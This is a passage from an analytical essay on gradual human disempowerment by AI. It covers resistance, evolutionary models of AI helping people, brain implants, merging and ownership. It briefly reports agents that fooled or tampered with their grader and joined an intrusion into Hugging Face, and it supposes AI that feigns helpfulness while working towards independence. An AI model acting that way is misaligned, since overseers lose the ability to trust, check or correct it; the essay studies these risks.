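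Sahoo's basic concern is still reasonable, because people do lose skills they don't practise. Sahoo proposes budgets for prevention that governments could not divert in a crisis, and a requirement that people debate certain important decisions themselves even when AI could decide faster. Sahoo acknowledges that this is inefficient but considers the inefficiency necessary to keep people able to govern. A country that accepts this inefficiency may still have to compete with countries that do not.

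### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out much of how societies react to new technology. In their account, each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička expects some losses to provoke a response that slows or reverses the process. Workers organize, voters demand new rules, and people who feel they are losing a freedom try to get it back, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

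English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also thinks that many of today's threatened workers are better placed to organize than earlier ones were, because they are highly skilled professionals. Others may side with AI because their jobs depend on it or they have become attached to AI companions, which could lead to open conflict between two political camps.

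The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world.

People's expectations of very advanced AI may affect society before the technology does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which these expectations change society enough to redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it. That warning is already reaching a wide audience through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which covered gradual disempowerment in October 2026.

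These points mainly weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and coordinate, but they discuss how AI could defeat resistance more than how resistance might succeed. If some countries keep people in influential roles, others could copy them, and a country that has removed too many people from such roles might reverse course while it still has people with the skills to fill them.

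Jedlička's critique does less to weaken the central premise that people lose leverage when institutions stop needing them. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio only if the studio needs screenwriters. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of revolts like the Luddites' were short-lived. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective before AI can do the resisters' work, when people may not yet feel enough of the harm to resist.

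Duvenaud expects later protests to make matters worse. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and could spend their days blocking roads, Duvenaud argues, a government could not tolerate protest as it does now. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because fewer would need to get to work. But instead of repressing the protesters, a rich government could offer them a generous income, which might calm them without restoring any of their influence.

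Jedlička does not predict which of these outcomes will happen. Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could continue for years before unrest interrupts it, and that a government could end up stronger after crushing the unrest.

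## The view that mutual dependence keeps the alliance together

The arguments about competition and about institutions both describe a time when AI can do without people. AI systems still depend on people to supply their electricity, chips and data and to repair them when they fail. Butler expected machines to be kind because they would depend on people in much the same way. This expectation fails if AI can need people without gaining anything by helping them, or if AI stops needing people at all.

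### How partnerships between species break down

A mutualism is a relationship between two populations that helps both survive or grow. Licklider's fig tree and its insect are one example, and clover and the soil bacteria called rhizobia are another. The bacteria live in lumps on the clover's roots, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return.

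Fertilizer gives clover the nitrogen it would otherwise get from bacteria in its roots. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) studied how 33 years of fertilizing had changed this partnership at a research site in Michigan. They used soil from fertilized and unfertilized plots to infect clover seedlings with bacteria, then grew the seedlings without added nitrogen. The clover's usual partner was about three times rarer in the fertilized soil. An inferior version of the bacteria's partnership genes was more than 28 times as common in the root nodules of seedlings that received bacteria from that soil. When they needed the bacteria again, these seedlings grew less than those given bacteria from unfertilized soil, and each change accounted for about half of the difference.

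A partner can also become self-sufficient. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each unable to make an amino acid that the other supplied. Without stress, the two strains lived together for the whole experiment, about 80 generations. The researchers then exposed 96 mixed populations to lethal levels of salt or a toxic chemical. Seventy-eight recovered, but each contained only one strain, which had evolved another way to make the amino acid its partner used to supply. This independence was the main reason the surviving strains recovered, since those that had recovered from one stress did about as well under the other.

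Some partners stop helping but keep taking the benefits. Yucca moths pollinate yucca plants and lay their eggs in the flowers, where the larvae eat some of the seeds. According to *From friend to foe and back*, some lineages of these moths stopped pollinating but went on laying eggs.

Partners can protect themselves by rewarding those that help. *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species* describes how *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of clover, gives more carbohydrate to the root fungi that benefit it most, while the fungi favour the roots that feed them best. Whether people could do the same with AI is central to the case for mutual dependence.

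### Tools that might learn to build themselves

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve, and urged them to start shaping these organisms early. The computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms of the time still needed people to create them. Farmer and Belin thought that such things could still be alive, since many natural organisms cannot exist without others.

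Farmer and Belin expected the relationship to begin as a symbiosis in which people redesign machines for the benefit of both. Cars already evolve in this sense, because engineers alter their blueprints from one model to the next. But machines could gain control of their own blueprints, which would make them "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Farmer and Belin thought economic and political pressure would push artificial life towards human levels of intelligence or beyond, and that it might then compete with people. They did not think this had to end badly, and hoped that people's successors might be wiser than people.

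In a mathematical model published in November 2026, Lo and Zhao give a rule for when a machine that still depends on people would help them. Farmer and Belin give no such rule.

### When helping people pays

The model tracks copies of AI systems, each using a fixed amount of computing power. A lineage is a group of copies that share an inherited policy, such as models built with the same training recipe. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Lineages whose copies pay for more new copies become more common.

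In a normal generation, a self-directed copy spends everything it earns on making new copies. An aligned copy spends a share *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" here describes the copy's behavior, not its aims.

Each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, a failure that hits every copy in a lineage at once because the copies share software, data or hardware. Such a failure could be very large, because many copies can run at the same time. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents simultaneously on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shock, copies need restoring. Human restoration, h_H, is the number of copies in the next generation that each copy gains if people help it. Self-restoration, h_A, is the number each copy gets without people.

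People help an aligned copy with probability *s*, which Lo and Zhao call the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. At *s* = 1, people restore all the copies that helped them and no others. At *s* = 0.5, they restore copies without regard to behaviour.

If people do not favour the copies that helped them, helping people never gives a copy an advantage over the others. Suppose two lineages both need people to repair their data centres, and one spends a tenth of its resources on keeping people healthy while the other spends nothing. Healthier people can repair more data centres, but if they repair both lineages' data centres equally, the lineage that kept them healthy falls behind the other.

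Preferential restoration changes this because it works like insurance. In an example with *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, two shocks occur in 100 generations. A lineage that never helps people dies out at the first shock. If all its copies help, it survives, but makes 10 per cent fewer new copies in each of the 98 normal generations. If a fifth of its copies help, it makes only 2 per cent fewer in normal generations, although people restore only a fifth of its copies after each shock. It ends up about 170 times as large as the lineage in which every copy helps, and nearly four times as large as one in which only 5 per cent help, which makes more new copies in normal generations but loses more in each shock.

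If people offer nothing except restoration, and *s* is above 0.5, the share of aligned actions that selection favours is:

favoured share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(h_A/h_H)/*r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are common or helping requires few resources. It comes from the simplest case, in which targeting is perfect and copies do not restore themselves. If a share *f* of the copies help, the part of long-run growth that depends on *f* is *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*), which is greatest when *f* = *p*/*c*. The next term subtracts for human mistakes, because a copy has less reason to help if people may restore it even when it doesn't. The last term subtracts for self-restoration, because a lineage that can restore itself has protection it would otherwise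 have to earn from people.

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (h_A/h_H) | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.204 or more | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.855 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Even under perfect conditions, selection favours helping people only a fifth of the time. It favours no help at all once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it. AI could therefore stop helping people long before it stopped needing them. The last row combines two moderate problems, either of which alone would leave some reason to help.

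Under the formula, if engineers also make AI more reliable and shocks become half as common, the highest possible share in this example falls from 0.20 to 0.10, because a lineage that rarely fails needs less insurance.

### Paying for help in normal times

People can also reward AI when nothing has gone wrong, for instance with data, hardware or money. Let *B* be the reward a copy receives, as a fraction of what it normally earns. Selection then favours helping all the time if *rB* is at least *c*, meaning that the extra reward an aligned copy can expect is at least as large as what it loses by helping. With *c* = 0.10 and a targeting accuracy of 0.9, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

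This result supports the alliance better than the result on restoration. It holds even if shocks are rare and AI can fully repair itself, because the AI still earns more by helping. It also looks more like the present, when customers pay for useful AI every day rather than waiting for it to break down.

But people can offer such rewards only if they have something AI lineages can use to grow. If AI erodes wages, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people would need income from property or the state to provide these rewards. They would also have to make up for what AI gives up by helping them, which would be more if AI could earn far more by serving other AI systems.

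### Three ways dependence can fail

A lineage can spend resources on helping people or on repairing itself. Each unit spent on helping people yields *r*h_H/*c* units of restoration after a shock, which is 9 units when *s* = 0.95, *c* = 0.10 and h_H = 1. If a unit spent on self-repair yields 8, selection favours helping people and no spending on self-repair. If better technology raises that yield to 10, selection favours self-repair and no help for people. The switch is abrupt, and it happens even though people have not become any worse at rewarding help.

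The stressed bacteria followed a similar path, which suggests that relying on shocks is risky. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, more frequent shocks always strengthen the reason to help people, because only people's help varies with a copy's behaviour. But once self-repair takes few enough resources, more frequent shocks favour investing more in self-repair instead.

Growth in the AI population can also weaken its dependence on people, even if no technology improves and nobody becomes careless. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each shock. As the AI population grows, each copy can expect less human help, but its ability to restore itself stays the same. In the example with perfect targeting, a lineage might start with self-restoration worth 1 per cent of human restoration, which gives a favoured share of 0.19. When the AI population is ten times larger, self-restoration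 is worth 10 per cent as much as human restoration and the share is 0.10. The share reaches zero once the population has grown a little over twentyfold.

This loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks will eventually shrink the population, and helping may be worthwhile again. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the supply of help is fixed. That is true of a technician, who can replace only so many broken machines in a day, but not of a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as a thousand.

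People might also stop rewarding the right AI systems. Checking what an AI did takes effort, and if its good behaviour benefits everyone, each person does better by leaving the checking to others. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately. In the example with no self-restoration, accuracy must exceed 0.855. To reach that level, more than 71 per cent of people must target their help, even if they never make a mistake.

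If people who don't target enjoy the benefits equally, those who do are at a disadvantage, and in the model their share of the population falls towards zero. A benefit that goes only to people who target can keep targeting going, but a critical mass of them may be needed first. AI offers no benefit for good behaviour until enough people reward it, so a society that starts below this level may never reach it. The benefit from AI grows as AI becomes more common, which lowers the critical mass. Targeting can therefore survive if AI spreads quickly enough, but die out if it spreads more slowly.

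This third failure is the easiest to prevent. Societies already pay specialists to inspect food and aircraft, and use taxes so that people can't avoid the cost. A public inspectorate could test AI systems for everyone. It would need to be highly accurate, though, and some systems try to fool their examiners. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

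### Enough help to keep people alive

Selection may favour some help for people, but less than people need. Lo and Zhao describe the human population with this equation:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × (*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm)

Here *f* is the share of AI actions that help people. Exposure is how strongly AI affects people, and it rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. The benefit comes from aligned actions and the harm from self-directed ones, such as using up resources that people need.

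When AI is rare, exposure is low and people can grow in number even if most AI actions harm them. As AI becomes more abundant, its effects can outweigh everything else. The share of helpful actions people then need is:

required share = (harm − growth without AI/maximum exposure)/(benefit + harm)

If exposure has no maximum, the term for growth without AI disappears. If a helpful action also does as much good as a self-directed action does harm, people can survive only if at least half of AI actions help them. But in the worked example, selection favours a helpful share of at most 0.20. People could survive on that share only if a helpful action did more than four times as much good as a self-directed action did harm. When self-restoration is worth a tenth of human restoration, the favoured share is 0.10, and a helpful action must do almost nine times as much good.

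The favoured share, which makes AI lineages grow fastest, depends on shocks, costs and human rewards, while the required share depends on how much harm people can bear. The two shares therefore differ, and nothing in the model makes them converge.

In the model, a shortfall leads to human extinction only if AI can also grow faster than people without any human restoration. An AI population that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive people to extinction. As people decline, they restore fewer copies, so shocks shrink the AI population and it does less harm. In one simulation, AI grew while people declined, then the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again. Only a fifth of the AI's actions helped people, but they survived because the AI population collapsed without enough people to restore it.

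If AI can restore itself, human population growth and AI help can reinforce each other. More people can restore more copies, which makes helping people more valuable. If the population shrinks, helping people becomes less valuable, which may speed the decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early shocks tended to be good for people, because they slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to increase.

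Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values at random, assuming no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 per cent of them. With a normal-time reward of 20 per cent, this rose to 36.4 per cent. Nobody knows the true values, and Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities of survival. They support the earlier point that rewards in normal times are a much stronger basis for the alliance than repair after disasters.

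Lo and Zhao also study direct human control over which AI systems spread. They find that this control can establish helpful behaviour but cannot guarantee that the behaviour lasts once the control ends.

### A model in which dependence does not evolve

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about mutual dependence, provided that institutions govern it. People rely on AI for memory, prediction and physical help, while AI relies on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Chakraborty asks whether this relationship would become stable or run out of control.

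The model tracks people's and AI agents' physical security, trust and social legitimacy, along with each AI agent's freedom to develop. If *x* stands for all these quantities, they change according to the equation:

rate of change of *x* = *b* − *Ax* − *νx*³

The term *b* is support from outside, and the cubic term prevents unlimited growth. *A* is the damping from forces such as governance minus the amplification from mutual benefits. Chakraborty proves that if the weakest damping exceeds the strongest amplification, the system has a single resting point and reaches it from any starting state. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet.

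However, a stable outcome can be a bad one. Chakraborty calls any resting point of the equation a "coexistence equilibrium", even if people do badly there. Conflict also adds damping to the equation, so more conflict can make the system more stable while making people worse off.

A simpler simulation with four quantities (human viability, AI development, governance and conflict) does produce distinct good and bad outcomes. Chakraborty varied the starting levels of AI development and governance. The system reached coexistence from 52.5 per cent of the starting points, domination by AI from 40.5 per cent, and a state with little benefit from the remaining 7 per cent. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels led to domination. The percentages depend on the grid of starting points and the chosen settings, so they do not estimate the odds for real societies.

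On Chakraborty's index of coexistence, the governed case scored 0.991, compared with 0.320 without governance and 0.352 with too much. The score for heavy governance is low partly because the index counts AI development as part of success, so a society that held AI back would score poorly even if its people did well.

Chakraborty fixes how much each side benefits from the other and asks where the relationship settles. Lo and Zhao instead let competing AI lineages change how much they help, which shows how a stable partnership could decay from within. Fertilized clover is closer to Lo and Zhao's model, because decades of fertilizer changed the bacteria themselves. Chakraborty's result is useful while dependence stays roughly constant, but it cannot predict how long that will last.

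### What the evolutionary model leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume that each AI generation inherits its policy from the last, and that selection then changes how common each policy is. In simulations that began with mostly helpful AI, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the share of helpful AI that selection favoured, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. Developers can change a model's behaviour in a single round of training, so their decisions will probably matter more than slow selection among inherited policies. A company could train its AI to help people even where selection would favour less help. It could also release a new version of its AI that can repair itself.

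The model also assumes that copies in a lineage choose their actions independently, so that some help people while others don't. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they may well behave alike. In the OpenAI evaluation, about 700 agents took part in the same intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider lineages in which every copy takes the same action in a given generation. Selection then favours either always helping people or never helping them.

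This makes the conditions for helping much stricter. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and perfect targeting, the formula for such lineages favours help only if self-restoration is worth less than about 0.6 per cent of human restoration, compared with 20.4 per cent for independent copies. Even if AI cannot restore itself at all, targeting accuracy must exceed 99.4 per cent. Real lineages probably fall between the two cases.

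Population growth is a poor measure of how well people live. Birth rates have fallen in many rich countries without people becoming poorer or less healthy. A growing population may also have no influence. Farm chickens far outnumber their wild ancestors because people find them useful, but they have no say in how farms are run. The survival threshold therefore concerns extinction, and people could pass it and still be disempowered.

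Another difficulty is that AI systems may need only some people, such as electricians, chip makers and power station staff. The systems could still depend heavily on human upkeep while most people had nothing to offer them. This dependence would give the necessary workers some leverage, but everyone else would have to rely on those workers being willing to use it on their behalf.

Finally, nobody in the model plans ahead. People who understood it could deliberately keep AI dependent, for example by refusing to automate repairs or by requiring human approval before a failed system restarts. They would have to give up some speed and reliability, which would tempt rivals not to do the same. An AI system that could plan might help people while it needed them and work towards no longer needing them. People could infer little from its good behaviour during that time about how it would behave afterwards.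 Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might adapt deliberately or influence the institutions that judge them, but their equations include neither possibility.

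## The view that merging with machines keeps the human part

Dependence between people and AI can end when one side finds a substitute for the other. Merging would prevent this if it made the two impossible to separate, but the word has two meanings. Engineers want to connect individual brains to computers, while evolutionary biologists ask whether humans and AI could become one unit that natural selection keeps or discards as a whole. The parts of such a unit would survive or disappear together, but a person with an implant could still compete with AI and lose.

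### The case for a faster link

People in Silicon Valley call the joining of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", as Vance reports in *The Merge*. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 television interview in which Musk said that people communicate at a peak of about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. For an AI working at that speed, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. Musk therefore expects any technology that speeds up human communication to improve alignment between people and machines.

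Musk also wants people to stay competitive with AI. According to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), Neuralink's ultimate goal is to let people handle information fast enough to keep up, so that machines extend people rather than replace them.

People may not need to send much data to keep AI in line with their wishes. For example, a judge can close a factory with one word, and the hard part is finding out whether it should be closed. Staying competitive is more demanding, because a person joined to a computer must outperform an AI working alone as well as people without implants.

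### What implants can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

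Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026). By November it had more than 30, and US regulators had approved a larger trial that could support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In March 2026, China approved an implant made by Neuracle for clinical use. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) describes this as a world first for an invasive system.

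One Neuralink participant has controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, a score that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Able-bodied people typically use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, so the best implant user seems slightly faster than an able-bodied mouse user. But laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, and Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, advises care with such comparisons. Neuralink also trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which cut recalibration for some users from about ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

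Other implants decode typing or speech. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, has used a speech implant independently for two years with that accuracy and works full time. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who reached about 80 Mandarin characters a minute when she attempted to speak and about 110 when she formed the words silently. Fluent speakers often exceed 200 characters a minute.

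Musk concedes that present devices fall far short of the link he imagines. Some hardware can carry more data than people now send through it. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but this measures how much information the device can collect, not how much a user can send. All the users described here regained abilities they had lost to illness or injury. A healthy person who can speak and use a mouse would gain little from the same devices.

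### The brain stays slow

A faster link between brain and computer speeds up the messages, but the brain still has to understand them and decide what to do. 方 (2026), in *开辟脑机接口“通信带宽”增强新范式*, reports that the senses send the brain about 11 million bits per second, but that conscious thought, decisions and language run at only 10 to 50. If these figures are comparable with the cursor scores, the best user is already within that range, and a perfect implant could be only about four times faster.

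Suppose an AI takes 1 second to propose a change to a contract, and a person takes 15 seconds to read it, 40 to think and 5 to type an answer. An implant that sends the answer instantly cuts the total from 61 seconds to 56. If it could also put the proposal into the person's mind instantly, the total would be 41 seconds, while a rival that lets the AI decide alone needs 1 second. An implant therefore doesn't remove the delay that drove people out of high-frequency trading.

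The brain's own speed isn't completely fixed. Fang, a psychologist at Peking University, and colleagues found that people with a faster alpha rhythm, a regular wave of brain activity, could follow faster speech. Speeding up this rhythm with electrical stimulation helped people understand speech that had been too fast for them, as did listening to sounds repeated at a faster rate. Fang suggests that future interfaces could use this to enhance the brain as well as read it. But the experiments improved the understanding of speech, not judgement, and even doubling the speed of thought in the contract example would save only 20 seconds.

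Someone with an implant also gains by relying less on their brain. Neuralink has demonstrated a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target the software infers, so the user doesn't have to steer it across the screen. Software could also draft a whole reply from a vague intention. In the contract example, a person who accepts every proposal immediately will overtake one who takes the 40 seconds to think. Competition could then remove human thought from a decision even though the human is still connected to the machine.

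An early response to Musk in The Conversation also suggested that there may be less reason to include people as the machine improves. In the article's example, a tiny change to an image can make a machine badly misidentify a face, but an airport guard may not make the same mistake. The guard is useful as long as the two make different errors. But the guard does not need an implant to look at a face again.

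If only some people could afford implants, merging might keep those people relevant while everyone else fell behind both them and the machines.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Another way to deal with a slow brain is to replace it gradually. In a well-known philosophical thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and no single replacement seems to turn a human into a machine. Some philosophers conclude that the person survives the process.

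Copying a brain exactly brings no competitive advantage by itself. An electronic copy makes the same errors as the original, although engineers might be able to run it faster. Replacing parts of the brain with better ones would bring an advantage, but it would also change what the person thinks. A new memory for telephone numbers would change little, but a new way of weighing a promise against a profit could produce a system with the person's name and memories that makes choices they would have rejected.

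Whether merging preserves human participation depends on what people want to keep. Complete replacement eliminates the biological part, even if every step is voluntary. If people care mainly about their memories and values, an electronic successor that keeps them might count as the same participant. For a half-replaced brain, it is useful to apply Baum and Laux's test of cause and effect, which is whether the remaining tissue could have changed the decision. If it never could, the biological part has survived without taking part. Today's implants are far from raising this problem, since they read signals from a small area of the brain and replace none of it.

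### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Merging in the biologists' sense requires parents to pass the merger on to their children. But a child of two implant users is born with an ordinary brain, so each generation has to merge again.

In a major evolutionary transition, things that once reproduced independently become parts of a new individual and reproduce together. Animals and plants arose this way from single cells. The closest precedent for a merger of humans and AI is the complex cell, because it began with two unlike organisms. All animals, plants and fungi are made of such cells. A bacterium came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. The mitochondria lost most of their genes, some of which moved to the cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually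 have thousands. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, and they depend on the nucleus for most of the proteins they need to grow and divide.

In September 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* whether humans and AI could merge in a similar way. They suggested that people could become components of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). AI would then be "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

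Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this. AI influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub.

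These signs are evidence of dependence, but dependence doesn't make two things one individual. People have depended on writing for thousands of years without forming a new organism with it.

### Three routes to a shared line of descent

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains what else a transition would require. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection must hold for the combination of human and AI as a whole, so the combination must itself reproduce and pass on its organization. Rainey calls such a transition "autogenic" if one partner came from within the other's lineage, as AI comes from human work. He considers three routes:

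- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update large systems, which change the conditions in which people live and have children. The combination of human and AI has no offspring of its own, so this route stops short of a full transition. It would come closer if institutions allowed people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Evolving AI lineages form partnerships with people, much like the mutualism between clover and its bacteria. Their interests could diverge, so the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude partners that stopped cooperating.
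- **AI that children inherit.** Institutions ensure that each child receives an AI system derived from those the parents used. Families already pass on devices and accounts. Rainey considers inheritance the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

Rainey sets out conditions, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he does not predict humans and AI will meet them.

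AI models may change too quickly for families to pass them down. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while developers may replace a model within a year. Parents who could choose would probably give their child the newest model rather than one descended from their own, so the child's AI would resemble whatever was on the market. Parents could still transfer what their assistant had learned about the family to each new model, and Rainey counts accumulated information as something a child could inherit. Even so, selection among families would probably take many human generations, during which AI could change hundreds of times.

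Companies could reproduce much faster. Rainey suggests that businesses might store their routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules in portable AI systems. Copies of these systems could then recruit people elsewhere and build similar organizations. For example, a chain of clinics might use an AI to handle hiring, training and scheduling. To open a branch, the owners would copy the AI and recruit 20 people. They would model new branches on the most profitable existing ones, so successful combinations of people and AI could multiply within months.

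But this kind of reproduction doesn't require any of the staff to have children. Rainey expects such organizations to select, train or retain people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines. The chain would also spread more easily if each new branch needed 15 recruits instead of 20. Selection acting on the whole could therefore reduce the human part that merging was meant to protect.

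### Which partner would be the mitochondrion

In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which took control, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, a subordinate supplier of energy. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. Control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate the whole, and having created AI would not protect people. If AI handles information and coordination while people keep the power stations running, people have the same role as the mitochondrion.

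Mitochondria have survived inside almost every lineage of complex cells, but they lost their independence. Hochberg, in comments to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls a transition between humans and AI "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organization. But we can infer little from the stability of the whole about whether life is good for the parts. People in the mitochondrion's position would avoid extinction but be disempowered. Unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria, which presumably did not mind losing their independence, people have reason to mind.

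Merging doesn't guarantee survival either. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has lost its mitochondria altogether. It gets energy by other means, and genes from bacteria took over another essential function. A merged part can disappear if something else can do its job, as robots that maintained power stations would do for people's jobs there.

The comparison is weakest on reproduction. A cell can make new mitochondria only from existing ones, which it passes on when it divides. But AI and people can multiply independently, since a company can copy a model onto thousands of computers without anyone having a child, and people can have children without AI. What helps one to multiply may therefore harm the other.

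Rainey's example of transmissible cancers may fit self-copying AI better. These cancers began as cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, escaped their hosts' controls, and now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages. Similarly, AI that could copy itself and obtain computing power outside human control would have come from a human lineage without forming a shared individual with humans.

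Institutions could try to tie an AI's survival to a person's. Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend more on how societies shape the relationship than on the technology. For instance, a law might allow an AI system to run only in partnership with a living person and require its operators to shut it down if the partnership ended. The two would then share an interest in survival, but the merger would last only as long as people could enforce the law, because any company or country that ignored it could copy its AI freely.

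## The view that ownership, law and aligned AI keep people in charge

Some researchers think people could leave the work to AI and still keep the power, as shareholders and voters do today. A retired shareholder can help choose a company's directors and live on its dividends without being able to do any of the company's work. Voters hold power over a tax office that most of them have never visited. Keeping power over AI in this way would require aligned AI and a legal system that continues to treat people as owners and voters.

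The researcher Tom Davidson made this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He described the reply as very rough and based on a couple of days with their paper, but several of the paper's co-authors responded at length.

### Income without work

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but the income from machine work still goes by default to whoever owns the machines. If AI systems earn nothing themselves, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the money.

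Davidson expects that if AI systems did earn wages, competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies could quickly add more chips and so more AI workers. The AI systems would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, states could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

Duvenaud objects that the same reasoning would show that corporations can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. Yet some corporations earn more than they spend and invest the difference in lasting advantages. Duvenaud also expects machine income to be as hard to tax as corporate income. If an AI-run firm spends everything it earns on new chips, a tax office has to decide how much of that is investment and how much is the AI's consumption.

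A more immediate difficulty is that most people own very little. Davidson says that only a small fraction of people will have significant income from capital. The law can also keep ordinary savers out of the best investments. When Duvenaud wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Such rules favour rich people over poor ones, but as another commenter pointed out, they restrict AI systems at least as much as people.

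Duvenaud's historical example has the same limit, because the wealth in it went to other people. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed the new industrial wealth. Their experience is a reason to doubt that old property will secure a share of a new economy.

### Truthful advisers and a small number of rulers

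Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top could lose power if their AI were aligned. He expects a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few AI companies to dominate, and dozens of people to control them. Each could have a truthful AI adviser, more capable than any human, that would warn them if their rivalry was leading to disaster. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish a broken promise the next time.

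In a comment on Kulveit's forum post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related argument that requires less cooperation. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so if an adviser tells them that a new company structure would leave them with none, they will vote against it. An AI could still make all the company's decisions, as long as people decided how to spend the profits.

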